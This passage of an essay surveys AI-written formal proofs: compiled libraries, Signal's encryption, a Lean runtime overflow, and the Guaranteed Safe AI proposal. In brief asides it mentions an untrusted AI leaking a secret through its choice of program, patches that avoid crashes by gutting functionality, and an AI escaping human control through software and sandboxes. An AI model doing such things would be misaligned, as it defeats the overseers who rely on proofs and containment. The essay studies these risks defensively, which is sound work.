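None of this guards against a weak specification. The AI may return any program that refines the specification, so the choice among refinements is demonic, and the user must be willing to accept the worst one. If a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. Human programmers wouldn't write that program, because they know what sorting is for. People who write specifications have long relied on this without noticing. An untrusted author could also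 choose a refinement that leaks a secret, like the agent that broadcast its hidden bit.

### Turning tests into theorems

People used to write such proofs by hand, which made them rare. seL4, the core of an operating system, has about 8,700 lines of C code and took roughly twenty person-years to verify. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a formal methods company.

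Nobody wrote specifications for these libraries. Each of them already had at least one fuzz harness, a short program that passes random bytes to the library so that testers can watch for crashes. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how the pipeline turns a harness into a theorem:

- It compiles the library and the harness into a single program for RISC-V processors. For code in C and C++, it adds checks that crash the program on an invalid memory access or other undefined behaviour.
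- It combines this program with formal models of the processor and of a Linux process, and generates the statement that the program never crashes.
- Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and the kernel checks it.
- If Claude finds a bug instead, it patches the library, and the pipeline generates a new statement for the patched program.

The theorem is that for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a memory error or a failed assertion. In the terms used here, the input is an arbitrary assignment, the operating system's responses and the layout of memory are demonic choices, and the theorem is a weakest precondition for "the program has exited normally". Without the added checks, the theorem could also hold for a program that reads forbidden memory and then exits normally.

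Some harnesses test for more than crashes in the library itself. A harness for a compression library may compress the input, decompress the result, and crash if it differs from the original input. The theorem then covers this check too.

The pipeline handled 239 harnesses and found hundreds of bugs. Some occur only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to reach. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), one was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib conforms to its published standard.

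The proofs are very long. Claude wrote 180 million lines in all (Smith 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). A program of 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. Nobody has to read the proofs, but generating them costs money, and Lim and colleagues list the token cost among the things that must improve before verification can become routine.

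The patches need more human attention than the proofs because the easiest way to stop a program from crashing is to remove most of what it does. The kernel can confirm that a patched library never crashes, but only the audit can establish that the library is still worth using. The pipeline therefore logs every patch for the audit, penalises patches, and gives Claude extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects.

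The trusted base includes the harness, the models of RISC-V and Linux, Rocq, and the computer Rocq runs on. It doesn't include the compiler, because the theorem is about compiled code. But most laptops and servers don't have RISC-V processors, so they run a different compilation of the same library, and the theorem doesn't directly apply to it. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof about a whole program for x86, which is much more common than RISC-V and harder to model. Anthropic's pipeline is also limited to programs with a single thread, whereas many servers and apps do several things at once.

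### A library that is correct on the first read

A fuzz harness usually makes one fixed sequence of calls, so the theorem covers only that way of using the library. Lim and colleagues give an example in which the proof would succeed even though the library has a serious bug.

Their library lets a client open a piece of data, read it in chunks, and close it. It stores the size of the data, cap, and the position of the next unread byte, pos. A request to read len bytes works like this:

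- If pos ≥ cap, return 0, because nothing is left to read.
- If len > cap, set len to cap.
- Copy len bytes starting at pos, then add len to pos.

The middle step should limit len to the bytes that remain, cap − pos, rather than to the size of the whole. The copy stays inside the data if pos + len ≤ cap. Working backward through the steps, the condition for a safe call is

pos ≥ cap, or pos + min(len, cap) ≤ cap.

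The harness opens the data, reads up to 64 bytes once, and closes it. During that read, pos is 0, so the condition becomes min(len, cap) ≤ cap, which is always true. The pipeline can therefore prove that this harness never crashes. But a client that reads 40 bytes twice from 64 bytes of data starts its second read at position 40 and copies 16 bytes from beyond the end. The Heartbleed bug of 2014 was an error of this kind, and it let attackers read private keys from servers' memory.

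Lim and colleagues propose a different kind of harness, which interprets its input as an arbitrary sequence of calls with arbitrary arguments and skips any call that the library's contract forbids, such as reading after closing. If the harness didn't skip these calls, a client's misuse would crash the program and make the theorem false even for a perfect library. Like a control envelope, this harness leaves every permitted choice open, so one proof covers every client that obeys the contract.

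Language-model agents built harnesses of this kind for 29 libraries from code and documentation, and the researchers checked the harnesses by hand and released them as open challenges. Proving them is harder because a sequence of calls can continue indefinitely, so the prover needs an invariant for the library's stored state. In the example, pos ≤ cap would be enough once the limit is corrected. Someone also has to get the contract right, because a harness that wrongly excludes a legal call can hide a bug, as the fuzz harness did.

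### Signal's encryption

A messaging program could satisfy the specification "never crashes" while sending every message unencrypted, so proving that it keeps messages private requires a specification of what its encryption should achieve. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, November 2026) announced that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code had verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to machine instructions. Its agents wrote over three million lines of proof, which Lean checked.

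According to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*, the proof covers the one-to-one messaging code in libsignal, Signal's main library, including its key exchange and the ratchet that keeps replacing keys during a conversation. The verification found no new flaws in this code. The proof does not cover group chats, the Android and iPhone apps, side channels (leaks through things like timing), or key generation.

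These exclusions are reasonable for a first proof, but they matter to users. If a phone generated predictable keys, an eavesdropper could read its messages even though the theorem would still be true. The app also has to display each message in readable form, so a compromised app could copy them all.

As with the 123 libraries, the theorem is about a harness. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) describes the harness as a program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not all of libsignal. How far the proof extends to the real app therefore depends on whether the app uses the library in ways the harness allows for.

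DeepMind describes this as the first formal verification of an implementation of a widely deployed cryptographic protocol. Whether it is the first probably depends on how much of the protocol has to be verified. A year earlier, *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* (Bhargavan, 2025) described a formal analysis of both the design and the implementation of Signal's new ratchet.

Verifying smaller pieces of cryptography is already becoming routine. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) presents CryptoProver, which in a matter of hours verified a library that Signal uses, without changing its executable code. People first had to supply contracts for the library's main functions, along with a collection of trusted mathematical facts. CryptoProver also verified the portable version of a ChaCha20 cipher implementation, but not the faster versions that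 use special processor instructions.

### Bugs next to verified code

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break a verified program. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a version of zlib, and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for files under a gigabyte. (By itself, that theorem would also hold for a "compressor" that returns every file unchanged. lean-zip has further proofs about the compression format.) The tester removed the theorems and documentation, so that nothing would reveal that the code was verified, and had a Claude agent attack it.

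After about 106 million test runs, the agent had found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it had found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes, but 64-bit arithmetic starts again from zero at 2⁶⁴. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum comes out as 23, so the runtime reserves 23 bytes and then tries to read a vast number of bytes into them. A 156-byte ZIP file with a false size in its header can trigger this. The same false size could also crash lean-zip's archive reader, which had no proofs.

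These results are good evidence that proofs work where people apply them. They also show why an attacker would ignore the verified code. The runtime is part of the trusted base, and someone who read only the theorem would not learn that the archive reader had been left out. Keles would like people to name the verified properties and the part of the system they cover, instead of calling software "formally verified".

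### When the AI also writes the specification

If proofs are easy to produce and specifications are not, the obvious next step is to have the AI write the specifications too. In *The proof is in the spec* (2026), Tolmach and Klaus, who write for a verification company, give examples of what can go wrong. Researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database that uses a published algorithm called Raft to keep copies of data consistent. Claude returned essentially the model printed in the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading AI systems, such formal models scored nearly 100% for syntax but about 46% for agreement with the code.

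In another test, a model trained to translate mathematics into Lean received the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Because the precondition was never true, Lean could prove this conclusion or any other from it.

Anthropic's pipeline avoids the first problem because it derives the program's model mechanically from the machine code. Where an AI must write the model, Tolmach and Klaus suggest running the model and the program on the same inputs and comparing the results. This testing catches some errors but doesn't prove that the model matches the program.

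Published standards help with the second problem. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), people or AI agents translate official descriptions of cryptographic algorithms into Lean. The researchers then review the translation against the standard, test it, and prove general properties it should have. AI agents write the remaining proofs but are not part of the trusted base. This works largely because experts had already spent years agreeing on what the algorithms should do.

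### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, propose extending this approach far beyond code. Their proposal requires three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. People could audit the proof before letting the AI act.

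The car and the drug pump already had this structure, as do the proofs about libraries.

| System | World model | Safety specification | What checks the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug pump | Equations for how blood absorbs and eliminates a drug | The concentration never exceeds a limit | Marabou and Rocq |
| Compiled library | A RISC-V processor and a Linux process | The harness exits normally for every input under 64 MB | Rocq |
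| Assistant that answers customers' emails | How people respond to what they read | No reply misleads or harms anyone | Rocq or Lean, if someone could write the other two |

The guarantee may be probabilistic. With the expectation transformers from the previous section, one would show that the lowest possible chance of a safe outcome is at least 1 − ε, where ε is the small risk that society will accept. The world model can assign probabilities to some events and leave others as demonic choices. The AI may help build the model and find the proof, as long as people can inspect the model and a trusted program can check the proof.

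Dalrymple designed a British research programme around this idea. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) describes its £59 million plan in *Safeguarded AI*. The plan includes a common language for world models and specifications, and a platform for checking proofs. ARIA had also planned to fund a team to develop the machine learning, but it dropped that part in late 2025. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), the programme's leaders said they would probably have selected no team, because they now expected ordinary progress in frontier models to supply many of the necessary abilities.

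Nora Ammann, another co-author of the proposal, has since taken over from Dalrymple and presents a revised thesis for the programme in *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA expected the programme's first applications to be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. It is now spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove production-grade software and hardware secure. According to ARIA, the projects' targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

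### Whether the world can be modelled

Andrew Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that such proofs will not give strong guarantees about AI in the physical world. Formal verification works by deduction from complete sets of rules, which biology, for example, does not have. Even with the rules, one would need accurate data about the AI's starting situation. Dickson thinks one can at best prove something about a rough approximation of the world.

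Supporters of the proposal can accept that last point and make the approximation conservative. The crosswind model sets limits on how the wind can behave without predicting it, and Anthropic's pipeline does the same for Linux's responses. A conservative model doesn't have to be accurate as long as it includes what really happens.

But a broader model also makes the theorem harder to prove, and a broad enough model makes it false, as happened with the tank when the residents could draw 12 litres. For an email assistant, the most conservative model allows the reader to do anything after reading a reply. Every reply could then lead to disaster, so no assistant can be proved safe. A useful model must exclude some reactions, and nobody has a theory of people for deciding which ones are safe to exclude.

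Using probabilities doesn't remove this difficulty. Suppose a proof shows that the chance of harm is at most one in a billion if the model is right, and there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important. The overall bound is the sum of the two, just over 1%. Lowering the proof's bound a thousandfold would barely change that total. The 1% estimate has to come from experience with the model or from expert judgement, and there is little experience with a new kind of AI in a new kind of situation.

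The results on code support Dickson more than they might seem to. RISC-V is unusually easy to model because engineers build the processors to follow a written description, whereas a proof about a drug relies on a description that people inferred from patients. Even a description of something as simple as how Lean reserves memory can be wrong, as the ZIP file showed.

### Whether harm can be a predicate

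Memory safety means much the same thing for every C program, so the pipeline could generate 239 specifications without anyone having to explain what the libraries were for. What counts as harm varies more from program to program. Keles compares software to a car, with the database as the engine and the user interface as the seat. He thinks one can state some correct properties of the parts nearest to people, but that there is no uniform notion of what it means for those parts to be correct.

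*A Causal Analysis of Harm*, by Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern (2022), proposes a formal definition of harm. Halpern also co-authored the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal. Roughly, a dose harms a patient if it causes an outcome worse than some default level and a different dose would have led to a better outcome. The definition is precise, but it depends on what would have happened otherwise, so it isn't a condition on the final state. A world model that can simulate both doses could supply the comparison, but someone still has to choose the default, and people who disagree about what doctors owe their patients will choose different ones.

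A specification doesn't need to define harm exactly if it forbids enough. The limit on the drug's concentration doesn't define harm, and it rules out some harmless doses. This approach works when the danger depends on a quantity that people can measure. For misleading replies, the only comparably safe rule anyone can write down is one that forbids all replies.

### Narrow domains

The supporters' most convincing answer is to use proofs in domains where people can write the model and the specification. The Safeguarded AI programme has moved in this direction, although the reason it gave for dropping its machine-learning work was the progress of frontier models, not a loss of confidence in world models. Software and chips are convenient domains to start with, and they also matter for safety because an AI that wanted to escape human control would probably have to get past some of them.

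Proofs about code could also strengthen the containment of AI agents. A verified sandbox would turn one of the largest assumptions behind PocketFlow's guarantee into a theorem, and an untrusted AI could write most of the proof. Verifying a sandbox would be a much bigger job than verifying a compression library, because an operating system runs many threads at once and handles calls from every program on the machine, in any order. An agent may output anything, so a proof about one fixed sequence of calls would be of very little use.
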